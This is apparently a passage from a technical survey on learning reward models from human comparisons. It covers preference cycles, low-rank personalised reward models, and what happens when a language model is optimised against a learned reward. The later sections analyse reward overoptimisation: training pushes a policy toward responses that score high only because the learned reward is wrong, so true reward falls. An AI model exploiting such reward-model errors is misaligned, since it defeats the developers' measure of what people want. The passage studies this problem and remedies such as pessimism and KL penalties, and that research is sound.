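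Xing also derives an exact test. Scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Votes from Chatbot Arena fail this test by more than chance would explain (p = 0.007). Using scores anyway loses only about 0.0034 bits per comparison, while a yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit.

A general preference model therefore has little to gain from cycles in such data. Zhang and colleagues showed that it can learn cycles when they exist: on four datasets of constructed cycles, it predicted every answer correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 62.9% right. No ranking can match more than two of the three answers in a cycle. The general model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter network and 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. But on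 RewardBench the model chooses between a better and a worse response, so the extra dimensions probably helped for some reason other than cycles. Bakshi and colleagues found that general preference models predicted new Arena votes hardly any better than scores did. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive and a cyclic part, so that one matrix doesn't have to represent both.

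Similarity between models accounts for most of what the Arena scores miss. Votes between two versions of the same language model are as one-sided as if the difference between their scores were 37% larger, and votes between different sizes of one generation are as one-sided as if it were 26% larger. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues explain that near-copies share most of their traits, so voters compare them on the few that differ, and differences in taste about the shared traits have little effect on the vote. The distance between two items therefore affects how consistently people choose between them, but not which one they favour. A correction with four to six parameters improved the predictions, mostly by modelling ties, and barely changed the ranking. These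 scores describe whole language models across many prompts, so the effect may be different for a reward model that scores single responses.

Pooling people's preferences can create cycles that no individual has. Suppose one person ranks three mugs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single reward function must get at least one of these majority preferences wrong, although a separate one for each person would predict every choice. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can match the majority's choices if and only if there is no such cycle. They also prove that, for at least three people with randomly drawn rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number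 of responses grows. With three people, three mugs and all rankings equally likely, it is only 1 in 18. The theorem doesn't cover how many comparisons the cycles affect, so it is compatible with the tiny loss on Arena votes.

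## Low rank across people: shared reward functions with individual weights

People seemed to use different metrics in the colour experiment by Canal and colleagues, so premise 4, that all the answers come from one metric, looks doubtful.

A developer who gives up premise 4 still doesn't have to learn each person's reward function from scratch. If tastes differ in only a few ways, each person's reward function is a weighted mixture of a few shared functions, so a new person adds only a set of weights to learn. Researchers also call this assumption "low rank", but it concerns a different matrix.

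### Two matrices, two ranks

The metric matrix M describes one person and has a row and a column for each feature. The reward matrix describes a population and has a row for each person and a column for each item, with each entry giving that person's reward for that item. Its rank is the smallest number of shared rows whose weighted sums can produce every person's row.

An example with four people scoring the three mugs from the first section shows how the two ranks can differ. In (height, glaze darkness) coordinates, mug A is at (0, 0), mug B at (1, 3) and mug C at (2, 1).

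| Person | Mug A | Mug B | Mug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: equal weights, ideal mug at (1, 1) | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| 2: the same ideal mug, but all weights doubled | −4 | −8 | −2 |
| 3: the taller the better | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4: the darker the better | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The first two people each have a metric of rank 2, the highest possible with two features, but a table of just their two rows has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. The other two people each care about a single direction, so each has a metric of rank 1, but a table of their two rows has rank 2, the highest possible for two people, because neither row is a multiple of the other.

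With more features, the gap between the rank of each person's metric and the rank of the table can be very large. If a million people share one ideal point and one full-rank metric over 4,096 features, their table has rank 1. If 4,096 people each want more of a different feature, each person's metric has rank 1, but their table has rank 4,096, given enough items. Premise 2 then holds for each person, but no one's answers help predict anyone else's.

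There is a connection between the two ranks when people share a metric. Up to a constant that cancels in comparisons, a person with ideal point u gives item x the reward

−xᵀMx + 2(Lx)ᵀ(Lu).

The first term is the same for everyone. The second is a weighted sum of the r coordinates of Lx, with weights that depend on the person. Ignoring the constants, a shared metric of rank 10 therefore gives a table of rank at most 11. If people share the ten directions but weight them differently, each squared coordinate also has its own weight, and the limit rises to 20. So the table can have low rank even if premise 4 is false, but a low-rank table is no evidence that any one person's metric has low rank.

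### Counting the unknowns

Let Φ be a matrix with B rows and p columns (B is now a number, not a mug). It turns an item's feature vector x into B scores, one from each shared reward function. These functions form the reward basis, and person i combines their scores using a list of weights wᵢ:

reward = wᵢᵀΦx.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which leaves each person with B − 1 free numbers. Φ has B times p entries, so the total for K people is

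Bp + (B − 1)K.

The table gives this count for p = 4,096 and B = 10.

| People | Total unknowns | Per person | Per person with separate linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41,050 | 4,105 | 4,096 |
| 1,000 | 49,960 | 50 | 4,096 |
| 100,000 | 940,960 | 9.4 | 4,096 |

With ten people, sharing reward functions saves nothing, because learning ten separate ones takes no more comparisons. With a thousand people, the average is 50 per person, almost the same as the 51 for a shared rank-10 metric with individual ideal points. PAL places each person's ideal point at a weighted average of prototypes. When its features enter linearly, this is equivalent to shared reward functions with individual weights, because averaging the prototypes gives the same comparisons as averaging their reward functions.

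In this model, a thousand answers from one person reveal only that person's mixture, wᵀΦ, not the functions that went into it. Recovering all B functions takes at least B people with sufficiently different weights, each answering enough questions to determine their own mixture.

B can also be larger than the number of ways people differ. Suppose they differ only in whether they like long or short answers. If weights can be negative, one function for length is enough, but non-negative weights require two functions, one for each taste.

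### LoRe

The idea is older than language models. Recommender systems use a few comparisons per customer to fill in a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product, a task known as collaborative ranking. But no table can have a column for every response a language model might write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), there are about 10⁹²²⁶ possible texts of 2,048 tokens. LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) therefore computes the shared functions from features.

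In their experiments, Bose and colleagues took 4,096 features from an existing reward model and left them unchanged. LoRe learns Φ and everyone's weights together by making the observed answers as probable as possible. Each person counts equally, however many questions they answered. This joint fit is not convex, because unknown weights multiply unknown functions. For a new person, LoRe keeps Φ fixed and fits only the weights, which is a small convex problem.

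The largest gain came on PRISM, a collection of live conversations in which people from 75 countries rated the responses of 21 language models. LoRe learned from 643 people and then predicted the choices of another 643, who had supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average. It predicted 71.0% of the new people's choices correctly, compared with 61.0% for a single reward function shared by everyone and trained on the same features.

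The gain was smaller for summaries of Reddit posts. There, LoRe learned from 20 workers and adapted to 20 others using 50 comparisons from each. With 150 comparisons per training worker, its accuracy on the new workers was 66.7%, compared with 64.3% for the shared reward. With 100 per training worker, the accuracies were 66.2% and 60.0%.

These two experiments test whether a few weights can capture some of the differences between people, but they don't establish how many weights are needed. Bose and colleagues used validation data to choose B from values between 2 and 50, and don't report the values they chose. With 20 training workers, the Reddit table can't have a rank above 20, so any larger B wouldn't limit its rank.

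The people in the third dataset, PersonalLLM, are simulated. Each is a random mixture of ten existing reward models, so the table has rank at most 10 by construction. For each prompt, the mixture scores eight responses, and the comparison is between the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. When the mixtures differed most from one another, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new people's choices and the shared reward predicted 86.4%. This shows that the algorithm can find low-rank structure where it exists, but human preferences may not have that structure.

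### How 2,500 comparisons could be enough

The 643 training people in PRISM supplied about 2,500 comparisons in total. A single linear reward over 4,096 features already has more unknowns than that. With B = 10 there are about 46,700 unknowns, or 19 for every comparison, and even with B = 2 there are more than three per comparison. If the number of unknowns determined the number of comparisons needed, LoRe would have learned almost nothing.

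It can learn anyway partly because a bound can depend on the size of the weights instead of their number, like the Frobenius-norm bound by Tatli and colleagues. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the learner limits a reward's weight vector to length Λ, its excess risk after m comparisons is at most of order Λ/√m, whatever p is. For an excess risk of 0.1, 2,500 comparisons allow a Λ of about 5, ignoring constants. A short weight vector can predict well if responses vary a lot in the directions that people care about.

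LoRe started with features from a network that had already been trained on other people's comparisons to predict preferences. That network's own score, a linear function of the same 4,096 features, correctly predicted 57.3% of the new people's choices before any training on PRISM. The 2,500 comparisons therefore don't include those used to train the network. A developer who has to build such features first would need to collect those comparisons too.

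The result is therefore consistent with a minimax bound, which concerns the worst case. It also means that Bp poorly predicts how many comparisons a developer needs when good features already exist.

The gain of ten percentage points for new people is harder to explain, because it comes from so little information. Four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible patterns, and if B is above 5, a person with four answers or fewer has more unknown weights than answers. But Bose and colleagues find that accuracy rises steadily as new people answer more questions, so at least part of the gain seems to come from personalization.

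### A rerun in 2026

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe on the same three datasets as a baseline for their own method. The table shows the percentage of new people's choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Shared reward, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Shared reward, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
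|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 |
| Reddit, 100 comparisons per training worker | 60.0 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per training worker | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 |

In the rerun, LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM disappeared, even though the new people supplied 9.6 comparisons each on average instead of fewer than four. A small gain remained on Reddit. On PersonalLLM, where low rank holds by construction, LoRe did worse than a single reward function for everyone.

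Lee and colleagues did not replicate the experiment exactly, because they fine-tuned all of Qwen3-0.6B, a small general language model, instead of using fixed features from a trained reward model. Fine-tuning gives the shared reward more room to improve, and LoRe may depend on features that already encode preferences. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since accuracy on new people rose only from 60.6% to 61.2% when Lee and colleagues applied their own method to PRISM with models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They also had an interest in beating LoRe, just as Bose and colleagues had an interest in beating the shared reward.

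The new method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), keeps the reward basis but estimates the weights differently. A neural network turns each of a person's comparisons into an estimate of that person's position in a space of preferences, with a measure of uncertainty. VRF averages these estimates, giving more influence to the more certain ones. Each shared reward function also has a position in this space, and functions closer to the person get more weight. Someone who has answered only a few questions thus benefits from what the network has learned about other people.

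VRF predicted 95.1% of new simulated people's choices on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, 4.6 points more than the shared reward. With real people, the gains were 2.0 points on Reddit, with 150 comparisons per training worker, and 1.4 points on PRISM. A reward basis can therefore help predict new people's choices, but in this study it helped much less with real people than with simulations that met its assumptions.

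Lee and colleagues also varied the number of shared functions from 4 to 20. Accuracy peaked at 8 functions on Reddit and PersonalLLM and at 12 on PRISM, then declined slightly as more were added. This comes closer to a test of low rank, but the best number also depends on the amount of data available to fit each function. On PersonalLLM, 8 functions worked best even though 10 reward models had generated the answers, but the researchers tried 8 and 12 and not 10.

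### How many ways people differ

The most direct way to find the table's rank would be to have many people judge the same items and then examine the table's singular values. This isn't possible with PRISM, because its participants wrote their own prompts and so judged different responses. When every column has only one entry, a single shared row can fit all the answers perfectly, however much people disagree. LoRe avoids this problem by assuming that rewards are linear in known features.

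Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, filled in part of the table by simulation. They gave the language model GPT-4o the self-descriptions of 1,500 PRISM participants and had it choose between responses in each person's place. They simulated 50 people for each of 2,262 prompts, producing about 110,000 answers, or 3% of the full table.

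Their method, PReF, uses a singular value decomposition of this table to get a first estimate of the shared functions and everyone's weights, and then refines both to fit the answers. The weights can be negative, and a penalty on their squares keeps them from growing too large. With 40 answers from each new person, using more than six shared functions helped little. The table's eigenvalues also levelled off after about six.

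This tests low rank, but on a population simulated by one language model. If GPT-4o reduces a participant's profile to a few stereotypes, its answers will vary in fewer ways than the real participants' would. The point where the curve levels off is also a loose measure of rank. In a sparse table of yes-or-no answers, the curve can flatten because the remaining patterns of disagreement are too weak to detect above the noise. If there are many of these patterns, together they could still raise the effective rank considerably.

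In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues simulated people using seven pairs of opposite traits, such as formal and informal, and assigned two traits to each person. This again builds in a small number of dimensions. A reward model trained only on one person's comparisons needed more than 500 of them to reach full accuracy, and PReF needed about a twenty-fifth as many to match it. PReF also chooses which pair of responses to ask about, picking the one for which its uncertainty about the person's weights leaves the most doubt about the answer. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

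They then tested the functions learned from these simulations on 28 volunteers from Harvard and MIT. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is evidence that a few traits are useful for real people, but it doesn't show that a few are enough. The personalised response was always a revision of the standard one, so part of the preference may be for revised responses in general. Comparing it with a revision based on another volunteer's weights would have been a stricter test.

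In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) started with the reasons behind choices rather than the people making them. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 human choices between chatbot responses and asked it to suggest why the person preferred the chosen response. This produced 4,469 distinct labels, which GPT-4o sorted into 230 categories. Only 21 categories each applied to at least 1% of the choices, and the most common were "clarity", "thoroughness" and "accuracy". These 21 cover more than 89% of the labels.

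Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the 89% as variation in preferences across individuals, but it measures label coverage. "Clarity" appears in 48% of the choices, perhaps because nearly everyone likes clear answers. If everyone shared the same weights for the 21 categories, the categories would explain many choices but no differences between people, and the people-by-items table would have rank 1. A single category can also hide a lot of disagreement. "Clarity" combines 474 labels, and people could rank responses differently by each of them.

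In a check with 50 human raters, more than 70% accepted GPT-4o's reason as one explanation for a choice, and 8.35% ticked "other reason(s)". But the raters were explaining strangers' choices. The study shows that a short vocabulary can describe most reasons for choosing a response. It neither assumes nor tests low rank in the table.

### Using facts about people

When a developer knows something about each person, such as age or education, this can take the place of individually fitted weights. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, describe a person by a list c of d numbers and set

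reward = cᵀΘx,

where Θ is an unknown matrix with d rows, p columns and rank r. The weights on the r shared functions are then linear in c, and two people with the same description get the same reward function. A new person needs to answer no questions at all, but nothing outside the description can affect their predicted preferences.

Without a limit on rank, Θ has dp unknowns. With rank r, it has (d + p)r − r². For d = 100, p = 4,096 and r = 10, this reduces the number from 409,600 to 41,860. Lee, Sun and Liu prove a matching improvement in how well a system chooses responses. With m comparisons, the average reward of its choices falls short of the best possible by at most order

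√((d + p)r/m),

compared with √(dp/m) for earlier methods. Both bounds carry a further factor for how well the training data cover the best responses. The proof also requires the non-convex search for Θ to start close enough to the right answer.

Low rank is an assumption here, and the researchers built it into the experiments. In the simulations, the true Θ had rank 1, 3 or 5, and the advantage over methods without a rank limit narrowed as the rank increased. The test on PersonalLLM used real responses and the scores of its ten reward models, but the researchers again constructed a low-rank Θ. A short description would also limit the rank of the table. If d is 20, the table's rank cannot exceed 20 under this model, whatever the rank of Θ.

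Other papers make the same assumption about a single person's preferences. For example, *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's preferences vary along only a few dimensions, even when they conflict or change over time.

### When the table is only nearly low-rank

People's reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of ten shared ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, analyse what happens when they are not. The method starts from an initial reward model for each person and learns corrections that all use the same k directions. In the simplest case, where rewards are linear in the features, the corrections form a matrix with p rows and K columns, and the number of comparisons needed from each person is of order

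(kp + kK)/K,

before the desired accuracy and logarithms. For 1,000 people, 4,096 features and k = 10, that is 51, as in the counts above. (Liu, Wang and colleagues divide the count by the target error ε, but the square root in their theorem implies division by ε².)

The price of approximation is an error that more comparisons cannot remove. Let T be the sum of the squared singular values that the k directions leave out, and let ν be the square of the k-th singular value divided by K. The guaranteed shortfall in reward then includes a term of order

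√((1/ν) · √(T/K)).

If the true corrections have exactly rank k, T is zero and the term disappears. But the term can be very large when the singular values fall off gradually. Suppose 1,000 people's corrections have an average squared length of 1 and singular values proportional to 1/j. The top ten directions capture 94% of the squared total, yet the term is about 6 before constants. With feature vectors of length at most 1, the corrections change a typical person's rewards by at most about 1, up or down, so a guarantee of 6 is uninformative.

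The term can grow when the singular values decline faster. If they are proportional to 1/j², ten directions capture 99.97% of the total, but the term rises to about 13 because the tenth direction is so weak that ν is tiny. Using a single direction would reduce it to about 0.5. The guarantee is useful when the first k directions are all strong and the rest are almost absent.

The method can still predict well when its guarantee is uninformative. On the Reddit summaries, it reached 74.65% accuracy with Llama 3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method, and 66.93% compared with 66.13% with the older GPT-J 6B. As with LoRe, this tests whether sharing a few directions is useful, but doesn't measure how quickly the remaining singular values decline in a table filled in by real people.

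## What happens to the guarantee when a system optimises the learned reward

Under premise 5, a system succeeds if it predicts comparisons drawn in the same way as the training comparisons. A shop that ranks its existing products by a learned metric nearly meets this condition. Training a language model to earn a high learned reward violates it, because the training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score high only because the learned reward is wrong. A small average error on the training comparisons doesn't rule out large errors on those responses.

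### A direction too small to learn

Suppose a person's metric has an eigenvalue of 1 in ten directions and 0.01 in an eleventh, and the items have a variance of 1 along each. The eleventh direction adds 0.02 to the average squared distance between two items, while each of the others adds 2. If t is an item's coordinate along the eleventh direction and the person's ideal is at t = 0, this direction lowers the item's reward by 0.01t². It typically changes g by about 0.02 for two random items. A rank-10 learner drops this direction, which adds at most 0.00005 to the excess risk, almost nothing by the standard of premise 5.

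Suppose a system produces an item 20 units along that direction. Its squared distance from the ideal is 0.01 × 20² = 4. Under the logistic link, the person would choose an otherwise identical item at t = 0 about 98% of the time. The learned metric puts the two items at distance zero and so predicts 50%. The training data don't help correct this error, because a random item almost never lies 20 standard deviations from the average.

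If the learned reward omits a direction, optimising it gives the system no reason to move that way, but another small error can push it there. If the learned reward wrongly rises by 0.05 per unit of t, the average squared error in g grows by only 0.005. Moving 20 units in that direction then raises the learned reward by one point and lowers the true reward by four.

### Low error with high regret

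Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this problem for linear rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, such as a trained language model, and its regret is the true reward of the best policy minus its own. They measure the error in the learned weights θ̂ by

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ S (θ̂ − θ),

where S is the average of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over the training comparisons. This is the average squared error in g on those comparisons, and maximum likelihood brings it down to order p/m. A wrong weight contributes almost nothing to it if the compared items barely differ in that feature.

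Their counterexample has four responses. The table leaves out a third feature that is zero for all of them.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward after one misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the m comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one, between responses 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first feature. The person prefers response 3, but their answers are noisy, and they choose response 2 about 27% of the time. When they do, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, and the system picks response 1 instead of response 4, with a regret of 1.

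More data of the same kind do not help. With 10,000 comparisons, the wrong weight adds less than 0.0006 to the average squared error. This contribution shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the expected regret approaches 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret stays at 0.1 or above.

### Pessimism and coverage

Their remedy is to consider every weight vector that the data leave plausible. The algorithm scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these vectors assigns to it, then picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, the plausible vectors include the true one with high probability, in which case response 1 scores at most −0.9. The reward for response 4 depends only on the second weight, which the data determine well, so its score approaches 0.1 and the system picks it.

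For a policy with average feature vector x̄, the pessimistic value is

θ̂ᵀ(x̄ − v) − f · √((x̄ − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − v)).

Here f is the error bound, of order √(p/m), and v is a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The square-root term is the coverage coefficient, ρ, which measures how far the policy's average response lies from the reference point, relative to how much the compared items vary in that direction. If S has no inverse, the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

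The regret is the sum of three differences. The first is the best policy's pessimistic value minus the chosen policy's, which can't be positive because the algorithm chose the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The second is the chosen policy's pessimistic value minus its true value, which can't be positive if the true weights are among the plausible ones. The third is the best policy's true value minus its pessimistic value, which is at most of order ρ√(p/m). The data therefore need to cover the best policy but not the bad ones.

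Achieving a regret of ε takes on the order of ρ²p/ε² comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. With p = 4,096, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, that is about 410,000 comparisons. If the best policy's average response lies 20 units from the reference point in data with unit spread, ρ is about 14 and the number rises to 82 million. Predicting new comparisons does not require the extra factor of ρ².

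Pessimism protects against errors that come from having too few answers, but not against errors that come from assuming too low a rank. If the true metric depends on eleven directions, a learner that allows only rank-10 matrices has excluded it before seeing any answers, and the pessimistic value contains no penalty for moving along the omitted direction. The saving from p² to r times p comes partly from ignoring directions that hardly affect the training answers, and optimisation can go wrong in those directions.

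### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a learned reward affects the true one. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised the rewards these models had learned by using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

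In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses and is expressed in nats. With d as the square root of this divergence, the change in true reward fitted

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

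They chose the first formula using n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

A missing direction can produce the same curve as best-of-n. If the eigenvalue is still 0.01 but the person's ideal is at t = 5, a linear reward fitted to data around t = 0 assigns 0.1 to each extra unit, however large t gets. When optimisation moves the average response to t without changing the spread, the true reward changes by 0.1t − 0.01t², which peaks at t = 5 and returns to zero at t = 10. For Gaussian items, the KL divergence of this shift is t²/2, so the change is about d(0.14 − 0.02d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The match doesn't show that missing directions caused the decline in the experiments, since other errors could produce a similar curve.

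More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced the later decline. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

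### Whether accurate reward models train better systems

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation. If this were true in general, average error would still be a useful guide to robustness. Later experiments suggest that its usefulness depends on how hard the system optimises.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on prompts with one correct and three incorrect responses, and on questions with several equally good answers. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. Best-of-16 sampling stays close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats.

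The score was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks at the start. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised that average to around 60 if they came from the same family as the language model and had been trained on similar prompts. Otherwise the results were much worse, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason to expect this. Benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, but during training the reward model scores responses from the current policy.

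Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They prove that some errors do no harm and others help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at the start, training concentrates on it and can stall there for a very long time, but a reward model that wrongly gives it −1 avoids the stall.

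They also prove that errors about improbable responses have little effect over a limited training time. The longer the training, the smaller a response's initial probability has to be for this to hold, and the limit shrinks exponentially. The result can therefore be consistent with the danger of rare items, since errors about them may matter in longer training.

Shang and colleagues changed the accuracy measure to ignore wrong rankings in which every worse response scores below the policy's current average, because training generally does not make those responses more likely. The new measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4.

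Other measures have done better in particular settings. In *R-Align* (2026), the reward models are language models that explain their verdicts. Their accuracy correlated at 0.366 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checked the explanations correlated at 0.947. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts the quality of the resulting responses better than other benchmarks.

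Which of two reward models produces the better policy can depend on how long the policy is trained. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges before and after training them to evaluate responses. When the judges reasoned before answering, the policy's rating with the trained judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 it had with the untrained judge at that step. When the judges gave only an answer, the trained judge produced the higher-rated policy throughout, with a peak of 961 compared with 476.

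### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy. In the example with the eleventh direction, moving the average response by 20 units produces a divergence of 200 nats. A policy limited to 10 nats can move it by only 4.5 units, where the squared distance from the ideal is 0.2 instead of 4.

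Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with such a penalty, plain maximum likelihood is enough. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let 1/η be the size of the penalty per nat. The best policy for any such reward multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor between e^(−η) and e^η. Data from the starting policy therefore cover every policy that could be optimal, including the best one. With N candidate reward functions and a failure probability of δ, the number of comparisons needed is at most

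6η e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε,

where C is close to 1 if the compared responses come from the starting policy.

The count grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but ε now measures the shortfall in reward minus penalty, not in reward alone. The exponential factor also makes the count grow quickly with η. The part before C rises from about 120 at η = 1 to 1.8 million at η = 5. Malik and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 per nat, which would mean η = 20 and a factor of about 8 × 10¹⁹ if their rewards lay between 0 and 1. The formula explains why a strong penalty helps, but it isn't useful for the weak penalties that developers use.

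The amount of data needed for a looser limit depends on whether answers about some responses give information about others. In the linear Gaussian example, ρ² equals the KL divergence D, so the count from Zhu and colleagues becomes Dp/ε², and doubling the allowed divergence doubles the number of comparisons. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an answer gives no information about other responses. Limiting the divergence to D replaces log(1 + 2qm) in their bound on the gain in true reward with the smaller of D and log(1 + 2qm), where q is again the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. Optimising beyond about log(qm) nats brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and q = 1/1,000, this limit is about 6 nats, and each additional nat takes 2.7 times as many comparisons.

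*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. Suppose a response has a starting probability of one in a million and the learned reward overrates it by 10 points. This adds only about 0.0002 to the average squared error. A policy that produces the response 10% of the time gains about one point of learned reward, but its KL divergence is only about 1 nat because KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself and is about 10,000. The paper replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence and proves that the data then only need to cover the policy being compared against, as with pessimism.

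Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

All these counts treat a response as a single choice. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) proves that the number of samples can grow by a further factor polynomial in 1/ε when a system takes several steps with random outcomes in between.

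### Collecting comparisons during training

A developer can also ask people about the responses the system has started to produce. To detect the eigenvalue of 0.01 reliably, with a standard error of half its size, a learner needs at least 40,000 random preference comparisons, even if it knows everything else about the person. About 14 comparisons would be enough if each were between an item 20 units from the ideal in that direction and an otherwise identical item at the ideal. As a general rule, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. The learner also has to allow for an eleventh direction, or it will treat the new answers as noise.

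In this setting, Wu and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty and plain maximum likelihood, the total regret over T rounds of questions grows like log T. The average regret therefore falls below ε after about 1/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors, though the bound still contains a factor of e^η. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves logarithmic growth, without any assumption about what existing data cover.

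Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, remove the exponential factor by choosing questions about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. Their method's total regret grows like T to the power (b + 1)/(b + 2), where b is a positive number that balances reward against distance from the starting policy. At b = 1, reaching an average regret of ε requires on the order of 1/ε³ comparisons, times a polynomial in the other quantities. This number grows faster as ε shrinks than it does with Wu and colleagues' method, but it depends much less strongly on η.

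Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated collection of comparisons, with a reward model making the judgements in place of people. In each of four rounds they gathered comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, retrained the learned reward and optimised the policy again. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest, so the old comparisons were still useful after the policy had changed. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and every variant they tried still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth.
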